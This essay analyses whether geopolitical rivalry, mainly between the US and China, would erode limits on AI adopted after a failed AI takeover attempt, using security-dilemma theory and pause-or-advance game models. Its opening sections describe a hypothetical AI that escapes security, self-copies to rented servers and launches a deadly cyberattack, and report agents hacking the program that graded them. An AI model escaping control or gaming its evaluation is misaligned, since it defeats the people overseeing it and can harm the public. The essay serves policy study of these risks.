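# Geopolitical competition and the survival of AI limits after a failed takeover attempt

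## The argument that rivalry would undo limits on AI

A recurring worry in AI safety is that an advanced AI system might try to take power from people. If such an attempt failed, governments would have a strong reason to restrict the technology. They would also have a reason to hesitate, because advanced AI brings military and intelligence advantages and its two leading developers, the United States and China, are rivals. According to a common argument, the restrictions would not last, because a government unsure whether its rival had stopped would bring the restricted systems back, beginning with its armed forces and intelligence services. No full takeover attempt has occurred, so the evidence for and against this argument is indirect.

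Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sketch how such a crisis might go, in a story they consider plausible but not their main forecast. In the late 2020s, AI systems do much of the work of AI research, and the American and Chinese governments have each merged their AI companies into a national project. One of the most advanced systems breaks through its security, copies itself onto rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Governments delete every copy. Stopping AI development would be ideal, but the American and Chinese governments each worry that the other will keep going. They agree to restrict the size of new training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and then need a way to check on each other.

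Suppose only one government limits AI. It caps training runs on its territory and bans some uses, such as AI agents that break into computer networks on their own. Its rival promises to do the same but allows no inspections. A year later, the first government's intelligence service still cannot tell whether the rival has slowed down, and the defense ministry asks for an exception.

### What counts as a failed takeover attempt

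In a failed takeover attempt, an AI system acts to gain lasting power over people or institutions against their will, and people stop it. Several other kinds of events can look much the same when they happen.

An accident involves no bid for power. For example, a faulty model that runs a power grid may black out a city. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts loss of human control as a kind of accident, which suits a study of inspection methods but is too broad for this question. Misuse is harm that results from a person's aims. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that humans planned and carried out the Chilean coup of 1973, whereas a sufficiently autonomous AI with goals its developers never intended might organize something similar by coordinating remotely. Officers who used AI to run their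 own coup would be misusing it.

An agent that breaks rules to finish a task is harder to classify. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. That looks more like an attempt to get a good score than to gain lasting power. Scher and Thiergart's story is itself ambiguous, since they never specify the escaped system's goal. A real cabinet could easily have logs of the copying and the attack but no agreed account of the motive.

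Whether an incident is labelled misuse or a takeover attempt matters because the two call for different remedies. After misuse, a government can reasonably keep a capability for itself and deny it to criminals. That makes much less sense after a takeover attempt, because a system that may turn on its operators is at least as dangerous when an army runs it as when a company does. A military exemption would therefore leave some of the worst risk in place after a takeover attempt.

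### Limits, restraint and reopening

Limits are binding restrictions that a government places on training, deploying or using advanced AI after an incident. A company's voluntary pause does not count. A state's restraint is unilateral if it keeps its limits whatever its rivals do, and reciprocal if it keeps them only if its rivals keep theirs.

Most advocates of a pause want a reciprocal one. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which primarily asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. But a mutual freeze would keep the weaker side behind by preserving the gap that existed when it began, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

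Reopening is the return of a restricted capability to use. It can happen in five ways, and the cap on training runs illustrates all of them:

- **Repeal:** the legislature lifts the cap.
- **Exemption:** the cap stays, but the defense ministry may exceed it. Such an exemption is also known as a carve-out.
- **Redefinition:** officials change what the words cover, for instance by counting one long training run as several short ones.
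- **Non-enforcement:** inspectors stop inspecting.
- **Secret work:** an agency trains a larger model in a classified facility.

Of the ways to undo a limit, only repeal removes it from the statute book. Counting the laws still in force would therefore overstate how durable limits are, perhaps badly.

### The four premises

Take a state that has adopted limits and has a capable rival. The argument then runs:

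1. The limits give up capabilities with high security value, meaning a military or intelligence advantage that nothing else available would give as well.
2. The state cannot confirm that its rivals observe similar limits.
3. A rival that continues would close the gap while the limits last.
4. The government judges falling behind to be worse than risking another loss of control.

Therefore the government reopens the restricted capabilities, security uses first.

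Baker and colleagues write that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. This is the core of the argument that rivalry would undo limits on AI, but much else must also be true for the argument to hold.

How much security a country gives up by keeping a limit on AI depends on what the limit covers. A ban on AI companions for children would not weaken an army. A cap on training runs might, because the same general-purpose model that writes marketing copy can also find flaws in an enemy's software. Even then, the military benefit of a better model is open to doubt. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing,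 energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars.

The premise about confirmation concerns what a state can know, so it can be true even if the rival complies fully. If the rival has shut down every large training run but cannot prove it, the state will be as worried as if the rival were cheating. Verification, meaning checks that do not depend on trust, would fix this, but *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as nascent.

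Whether a rival would close the gap depends partly on how long a limit lasts. A three-month limit might barely reduce a leading state's advantage, while a five-year limit might eliminate it. A state that is already behind would instead fear that its rival will pull further away. Politicians tend to ignore the length of a limit. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) disagrees, arguing that America's real advantage is its stock of computing power, not a few months of research.

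A formal model helps weigh the two fears against each other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets up a game in which two states each choose to pause AI development or to advance. In the baseline example, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, 1.0 if both advance and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. The units are arbitrary, and Gan notes that the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence.

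Suppose a state that has paused AI development discovers in time that its rival is secretly advancing. Strategic control is worth 4 units, and restarting wins back half of that unless the race ends in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in a two-state race is 40 percent, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 units. Restarting also brings 0.6 units of extra development cost and a loss of 0.2 units from the added danger to everything else the government values about surviving. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined 0.8, so the state restarts.

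A state that waits still faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from its rival's program alone, so this calculation favors reopening more than it may seem to. Baker and colleagues make the same point without the numbers: if an uncontrolled system would do global damage wherever it was built, a state that complies alone may put itself at a disadvantage while barely reducing the risk.

The result is also sensitive to the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race, which Gan puts at 40 percent. If that chance is above about 53 percent and Gan's other figures stay the same, the government does better to wait. A failed takeover attempt might raise a cabinet's estimate that far.

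### Each side expects the other to move

So far in the argument, the government has only responded to what its rival does or might be doing. But because, as Gan puts it, "the rival faces the same fear," the government can also apply the four premises to the rival and conclude that it is about to reopen.

In Gan's game without monitoring, a state's expectations about its rival hardly matter, because advancing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. A state that advances gets 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the rival advances. Both states therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they could have had 2.5 each by pausing. Expectations matter more when governments are less tempted to cheat. If the reward for a successful secret advance were 2.0 instead of 3.2, a state would rather keep a mutual pause than break it, but it would still pause only if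 it thought the rival was at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If both governments put the likelihood lower than that, they will drop the limits even if both sincerely want them to last.

This is why reopening could begin well before either side catches the other cheating. A nervous government might write a military exemption into the original law, or keep its research teams and chips ready for a restart. Each precaution is sensible by itself, but to the rival government it looks like the start of a breakout, in which one side secretly advances while the other keeps to the limits.

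The fear can also keep governments from setting limits in the first place. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from more ambitious AI rules to avoid falling behind each other. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, President Trump rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition," according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals to stop as part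 of a single policy of containing China. If officials in Beijing commonly share that view, they could see even a sincere American offer of restraint as a maneuver.

However, public statements are a poor guide to what either government would do after a real takeover attempt. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond the official replies and found skepticism among Chinese technologists and policy specialists, which they distinguish from rejection. Some influential figures told them they were interested in slowing down. In Leicht and Singer's interview, Singer guesses that Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A takeover attempt by a Chinese system would be strong evidence of that risk.

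### Where the argument can break

The conclusion needs all four premises. If the banned capability matters little to the armed forces, there is no pressure to bring it back. If inspectors can confirm that the rival has stopped, the government need not fear that it is continuing. If the rival is too far behind to catch up during the limits, it poses no urgent threat. And if a government fears its own systems more than its rival, it will keep them switched off even while losing ground.

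The argument's four premises are probably not independent, because rivalry tends to make them true together. The more a capability is worth in war, the harder a state will work to hide it, and the worse it is to be without it. The chance that all four premises hold is therefore likely higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be about 41 percent if each were 80 percent likely.

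The argument also rests on the assumption that reopening is the best reply to a rival's progress, but a government has other options. Salib argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage China to accept a mutual deal. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. A state might even threaten to sabotage a rival's data centers. Some of these options would make the rivalry worse, but each would let a government respond without dropping its limits at home.

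If the premise is false, that removes only this one reason for reopening the limits. Companies seeking profit could still get a cap repealed by lobbying, even with no rival state involved.

### Adoption, survival and speed

The four premises do not settle whether governments would adopt limits at all. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists what an event would need in order to produce an effective response. Among other things, it has to be sudden, people have to blame AI for it, and it has to provoke hostility to further AI development. Military events tend to fail the last condition, because a striking demonstration of AI in war may persuade governments to buy more of it. The post concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will bring an adequate response, but it leaves autonomous rogue systems, the case relevant here, to later research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)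 treats how a warning shot can lead to useful changes as an open question. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation, in the first case between enemies.

The argument concerns whether limits last once a government has adopted them. Rivalry is not the only threat to their survival. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they still wanted to, as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Limits could then fail without any government choosing to lift them.

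The argument predicts that security uses of AI will come back first, but not how soon. It is consistent with an exemption six months after the crisis or ten years after. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because a cap that holds for four years before the defense ministry gets an exception still gives safety researchers four years to work, even though it fails as the argument predicts.

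## The security dilemma and the conditions under which restraint is safe

Political scientists described the fear behind this argument long before anyone proposed limits on AI. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to groups living alongside one another with no authority above them. Each group worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power for protection. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which sets off a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" even if no group wants war.

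Many of the steps that a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when states can escape this problem. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also threaten German trade and colonies. Good intentions do not solve the problem, because governments cannot bind their successors. Even if Beijing fully trusted the current American president to observe a cap on training runs, it could not be sure that the next president would.

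Policymakers can also overlook restraint rather than reject it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author worked out what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never considered that neither might. He concluded that it was better to build.

In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of holding back while the rival goes ahead. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait for clear evidence before it responds. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb centered on whether the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash program thought it had enough of a margin to do so, while supporters warned that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Arguments about pausing AI often center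 on the same question of whether a state could survive a rival's lead.

### Attack, defense and the four worlds

In Jervis's theory, the severity of the dilemma depends on two features of military technology. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. If it takes more than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of attack, arms races are hard to avoid, and if striking first wins wars, crises become dangerous too. The other is whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A neighbor that relies on fixed fortifications causes little alarm because they can't be used to invade, but tanks are harder to interpret because they are useful for both attack and defense.

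Together the two features give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | First world: doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it. | Second world: the dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once. Closest case: most of history. |
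| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | Third world: peaceful states can show what they are by the weapons they choose, but aggression may still pay. Hypothetical case: missile submarines that the other side can hunt down. | Fourth world: doubly stable. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its technology really was. |

Europe appears twice because its leaders misjudged their weapons. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that attackers win, so they planned to strike first. But trenches and machine guns favored the defender, and Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Mistaken beliefs about a technology can evidently be as dangerous as the technology itself, which is a worry for AI because no two leading AI powers have fought each other and officials have little experience to correct their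 guesses.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, gives technology less weight, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If so, no mix of weapons would make restraint safe in general. But even powers that compete hard overall might leave a particular capability alone, and whether a limit on AI survives depends on how they treat the capability it restricts.

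### Where AI capabilities fit

AI covers too many activities to have a single place in the table. Four activities that a government might restrict after a takeover attempt belong in quite different places.

Offensive and defensive cyber operations both begin with finding flaws in software. An agency that finds a flaw can patch it or exploit it, and outsiders cannot tell which it plans to do. Attackers also rely on surprise, because a flaw is much less useful once the target knows about it, and Jervis considers weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic imagines a Chinese laboratory being first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model, which can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. The company argues that Beijing could have used such a model to penetrate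 critical American infrastructure. All this points to Jervis's first world, in which offense has the advantage and cannot be distinguished from defense.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence for the second. With access to Mythos, Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If defenders get each new model first and patch quickly, advances in AI could leave them better off. But browsers update themselves within days, while power stations and hospitals may run old software for years. So cyber operations probably belong in the first world as long as much critical software stays unpatched.

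Where governments cannot tell offensive AI models from defensive ones, they might still be able to tell offensive uses from defensive ones. When diplomats between the world wars objected that no fine line separated offensive from defensive arms, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some weapons lay well to one side of it. Similarly, an AI agent working inside a foreign power grid is clearly offensive, while one reviewing its own government's code is clearly defensive.

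AI that does AI research looks even more dangerous. A state can't shield itself from a rival's faster progress, so the obvious defense is to progress faster itself. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors, so that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then a durable lead. The preparations also look the same whether the motive is fear or ambition, because either way the state runs experiments in a data center full of chips.

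The case against placing AI research in the first world is that a lead may not compound. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that even a very intelligent system needs time to gather data and run experiments before it makes a breakthrough. Followers that spend a tenth as much or less arrive a few weeks or months later. If he is right, a state that pauses can win back what it loses, and AI research moves toward the second world. However, a lead of a few months is worth more if AI shortens the time each advance takes, which is a reason to leave AI research in the first world even if followers stay only weeks or months behind.

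Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is the best candidate for the fourth world. A method that stops a model from deceiving its operators protects the state that uses it and threatens nobody. A state might even gain by giving the method to a rival, because a rival that is less likely to lose control of its own AI is less dangerous. Jervis recalls a similar argument from around 1960, when some American analysts thought both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a rival that feels less vulnerable is freer to cooperate.

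Still, a more obedient model is also a more usable weapon, since a general who trusts autonomous agents to follow orders will send them on more missions. Alignment researchers may also need the systems that the limits forbid. Jervis describes a similar problem with missile submarines. A state that wants to protect its own submarines has to research submarine hunting, if only to learn what its rival could do, and the rival fears that research. A government laboratory that kept a dangerous model running to study it would arouse the same suspicion. Alignment work on published methods and small models fits the fourth world, but work on the most capable models belongs in the top row of the table because outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from an effort to make those models stronger.

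Decision support means software that sorts intelligence reports, warns of attacks and suggests options to commanders. Jervis counts warning systems as defensive, and a government with a clearer picture of its rival should panic less often. Both points suggest that decision support belongs in the second world, or even the fourth. But software that spots a missile launcher to warn of an attack can also pass the launcher's location to a bomber. Anthropic expects that a government could field a new autonomous targeting capability within weeks. If each side feared that the other could find and hit its forces that quickly, both would have reason to shoot first. Decision support probably belongs in the second world while it mainly informs people, and moves toward the first as armed forces come to depend on its speed.

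An AI system that tried to take power would probably rely on hacking and on improving itself or its successors, the two capabilities that best fit the first world. After a failed attempt, governments would therefore most need limits in the areas where it is least safe for one government to keep them alone.

### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

So far we have assumed that the rival wants only to be safe. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, calls states "greedy" if they want to expand for reasons other than security. Whether a rival is frightened or greedy matters a great deal to a state considering restraint.

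Jervis had earlier set out a model for each kind of rival. As course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, both models trace war to governments that wrongly expect a policy to win compliance. In the spiral model, a government threatens a frightened rival and makes it more hostile, while in the deterrence model, a government makes concessions to a greedy rival and encourages it to demand more.

Suppose the United States caps its training runs before China agrees to do the same. If Chinese leaders have been building larger models mainly because they fear American ones, the cap gives them less reason to continue and makes stopping less risky. It also gives them evidence about American intentions that a promise could not, because the United States has given up an advantage it could have kept.

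If Chinese leaders want dominance instead, the cap does not change that goal and makes it easier to reach, because they keep training and gain ground. They may also conclude that Washington is weak and would give way on other issues, such as Taiwan.

Washington might be unable for a long time to tell whether a rival was acting from fear or ambition. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that behavior alone rarely reveals which it is, so scholars have to go to the archives. Governments have mistaken fear for ambition and ambition for fear. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, agreed that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviets were planning aggression. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake, treating Hitler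 as a man with limited grievances that they could satisfy.

Many rivals are probably both greedy and insecure. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) thinks this is likely true of America's main rivals, and warns against sorting countries rigidly into one group or the other. Glaser summarizes the standard advice as deterring greedy states and taking more care with insecure ones, because strength may alarm them. Unilateral restraint would give a rival with both motives an opening, and an all-out race would confirm its fears. Reciprocal restraint suits such a rival better because it can ease those fears without leaving much to exploit.

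Suspicion can also change what a peaceful state wants. In a note to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser points out that a state that seeks only security will see value in expanding once it faces a greedy rival. An American government that would accept parity with a peaceful China might insist on superiority over an ambitious one. Officials in Beijing would see that demand as a sign of American ambition.

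A government can limit how much it risks on a guess about a rival's motives. Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before it risks more. Two governments might begin by keeping their AI agents out of each other's power grids, then cap training runs for three months, and only later for a year. If the other side cheats at any step, the loss is small.

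Reassuring a rival works better with some capabilities than with others. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that states can safely reveal their motives only where offensive and defensive arms differ and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. If the two kinds of arms look alike, a change in what a state builds reveals little about its motives. If attack is stronger, a concession large enough to convince the rival may also endanger the state that makes it. On this account, AI research and most cyber operations are poor places to start. Sharing alignment research is much safer, but a peaceful state gives up so little by doing it that it may not reveal much about the state's motives either.

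### Is China racing for dominance?

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues for treating China as a rival that wants dominance. It says that whoever builds the most capable AI systems will shape the rules for using them, and that democracies should have this responsibility. It cites the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI to censor speech, repress ethnic minorities and hack foreign governments, and fears that AI could free dictators from depending on human enforcers. It adds that Chinese military strategists see AI as their way to catch up with and eventually surpass the American armed forces.

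Anthropic also thinks a large lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper therefore recommends policies, chiefly tighter export controls on chips, that might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are evidence of carelessness but provide little evidence about ambition.

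Only one side can have a lead, so a strategy of staying ahead can create what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, in which neither side insists on expanding but no arrangement would make both feel safe. This can happen when each side feels secure only with a larger army than the other. If Washington needs to be a year or two ahead to feel safe, Beijing cannot feel safe on the same terms, and reassurance will not fix that. Anthropic replies that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is well ahead. That may be true of getting China to negotiate, but a deal that preserved the gap would face Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place.

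Critics doubt that China is running this race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies have used the idea of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI to match it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI." Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which makes them, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

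Chinese plans and spending are better evidence of whether China is pursuing AGI than the motives of the Americans who say it is, because a claim can be profitable and still be true. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Transformer* also finds no concerted move by the government to centralize computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require.

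Chinese scientists are divided about the route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to it, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that true general intelligence needs a body that can interact with the physical world. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States spends over a trillion dollars a year on its AI build-out, while China spends between 50 and 80 billion.

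Graylin rejects the claim that China would not slow down if America did. He notes that Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release and that developers are liable for harm their models cause. This is good evidence that Beijing will put some burden on its companies for the sake of control. It is much weaker evidence about security uses, because rules for public releases do not show what the army would give up. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Graylin himself says that officials at first scolded DeepSeek's founder for releasing such a good model to everyone, which suggests that they saw some strategic value in it.

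The argument that rivalry would undo limits does not depend on China's leaders racing toward AGI, and they probably are not racing in the way that many people in Washington imagine. If the United States stopped, ordinary commercial competition could be enough to keep Chinese companies advancing, and China could overtake it without trying to win. By Graylin's account, a Chinese food delivery company recently trained a very large model on Huawei chips and came within a few months of the American frontier.

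Beijing's aims could also harden in response to American ones. Chinese officials publicly reject "vicious competition," and the experts whom Qi interviewed fear containment. American advances also frighten some Chinese specialists. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Glaser argues that a state's military policy can change who wins arguments inside a rival's government, even if nobody there changes their mind. Something like this may already be happening in China. In the summer of 2025, the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this sentence had made life very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

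## How a failed takeover attempt changes the value of racing

A failed takeover attempt would cast the most doubt on the last of the four premises, that a government considers falling behind worse than risking another loss of control. Officials can discount loss of control while it is only a forecast, but after an attempt they would have logs, damage and perhaps deaths to consider. Even so, fear might not reverse their judgment, because a system that nearly took power would also show how much power such systems can bring.

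### The game of pausing and advancing

When two governments must each pause or advance, as in Gan's game, what they do depends on how they rank the four possible outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paused. In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, each government prefers to pause if the other pauses and to advance if the other advances, so a government advances only if it doubts that the other will pause.

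Gan derives the ranking from more basic judgments. A government's payoffs are:

- **Both pause:** C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- **It advances and the rival does not respond:** T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- **Both advance:** R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- **It waits while the rival advances:** S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

The chance of an AI catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Y is the value a government places on surviving, apart from strategic control. Z is the extra value of full strategic control, and χ is the share of control the government expects if neither side breaks away. Developing AI costs c, and pausing costs d. A catastrophe destroys Y and Z for both countries, whoever causes it.

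Gan's illustrative values are Y = 1, Z = 4 and χ = ½, with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent and costs of 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. These values produce his baseline payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma. An unanswered breakout yields 3.2, more than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, and a race (R) yields 1.0, more than the 0.6 from waiting while the rival develops (S). The premise about falling behind amounts to the second comparison, R > S.

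### What more fear does to the payoffs

Suppose a failed takeover attempt raises the risk officials perceive from 20 to 35 percent when one country advances and from 40 to 50 percent when both do. Gan does not work through this case, but his formulas can be applied to it. Advancing alone is then worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. Racing is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.8, or 0.7, and waiting while the other country advances is worth 0.65 − 0.2, or 0.45. A country no longer gains by breaking a mutual pause, but it still does better by racing than by waiting if the other advances, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.

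If officials put the risk from a two-sided race at 60 percent instead of 50, racing is worth only 0.4. Waiting is still worth 0.45, so the government does best to wait, regardless of what its rival does.

Only the first row of this table comes from Gan. The others put different beliefs into his formulas.

| Perceived risk if one country advances / if both do | Both pause | Unanswered breakout | Race | Waiting | Kind of game |
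|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 35% / 50% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.7 | 0.45 | Assurance game |
| 35% / 60% | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Pausing is always best |
| 20% / 60% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken: each wants to advance alone, neither wants a race |
| 35% / 60%, with control worth 5 instead of 4 | 2.95 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |

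The assurance game in the second row is fragile. A government gains only 0.05 by keeping to a mutual pause instead of cheating, but loses 0.25 if it pauses while its rival advances. It should therefore pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 83 percent likely to do the same. Few governments would be that confident about a rival whose data centers they could not inspect. A moderate scare would make a reciprocal pause possible, but the premise about falling behind would still hold.

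The two risks also affect different decisions. With Gan's other values, breaking a mutual pause stops being attractive once the risk from one country's program exceeds 34 percent. A high enough risk from a two-sided race makes joining one unattractive. An incident could easily change officials' estimate of one risk but not the other. Officials who blamed the attempt on haste might decide that racing is deadly but that a careful national program with no close competitor would be fairly safe. Those beliefs produce the game of chicken in the fourth row, where each government hopes to be the only one that advances.

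The last row is the most worrying for anyone who expects fear to preserve the limits. If the attempt convinces officials that control of such systems is worth 5 units instead of 4, the prisoner's dilemma returns, even though they still believe a race has a 60 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Any value above 4.25 makes racing better than waiting. These figures can't establish which effect would be larger in practice, but they do show that a fairly small rise in the value of control can offset a large rise in the perceived risk of catastrophe.

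A different model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar pattern. It holds the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe at 15 percent and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose two evenly matched states know fairly well how to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the winner takes everything. Under the paper's formulas, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

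When one state is ahead, it stops racing at a lower cost than the follower does. If the leader would win an even race 88 percent of the time, it pauses on its own once the cost exceeds about 1.4 times the benefit of winning. The follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6 times the benefit. Roussel and colleagues call the situation between these two thresholds Subversion, because the follower treats the leader's caution as a chance to overtake. A takeover attempt just frightening enough to stop the leader would therefore not stop the follower.

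### When fear removes the threat to restart

A government that catches its rival advancing will restart only if R is greater than S. Writing out both payoffs and collecting the terms gives Gan's restart condition:

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

This condition generalizes the earlier comparison between 1.2 units of recovered strategic value and 0.8 units of added cost and danger. With the one-sided risk still at 20 percent, it becomes 2(1 − p₂) > 0.6 + (p₂ − 0.2), which holds when p₂ is below 1.6 ÷ 3, the threshold of about 53 percent.

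The threshold rises if the rival's program looks more dangerous, because a government that already expects that program to end badly adds less danger by joining in. If the one-sided risk is 35 percent, the government restarts unless it puts the risk of a race above about 58 percent.

Fear above the threshold can undermine a mutual pause. When rivals are tempted to cheat, the pause depends partly on the threat to restart, because a cheater caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0 instead of a breakout worth 3.2. A government frightened enough to stop alone would not carry out that threat. A rival that knows this can advance without fear of starting a race. Better monitoring does not help, because the frightened government would not restart even if it detected the cheating.

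This problem arises in the more dangerous scenario behind Gan's model, in which a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable.

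Whether the rival takes advantage depends on its own beliefs. If it also puts the risks at 35 and 60 percent, a breakout is worth 2.45 to it and a mutual pause 2.5, so it has no reason to cheat. If it still believes the original 20 and 40 percent, it expects to gain 0.7 by advancing. When it does, the frightened government, which keeps its limits, has its payoff fall from 2.5 to 0.45. The danger therefore comes from unequal fear, which a takeover attempt could easily produce. The attempt would probably begin in one country's systems, and that country's government would hold most of the evidence and might want to classify it. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs to future work, although the effect of an incident may depend on them more than on anything else in the model.

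A frightened government could look for a threat it would be more willing to carry out, such as a law that automatically lifts the limits if inspectors catch the rival cheating. But the rival might expect the legislature to repeal the law before it was triggered, and the law would give the defense ministry a ready-made way to get the limits lifted.

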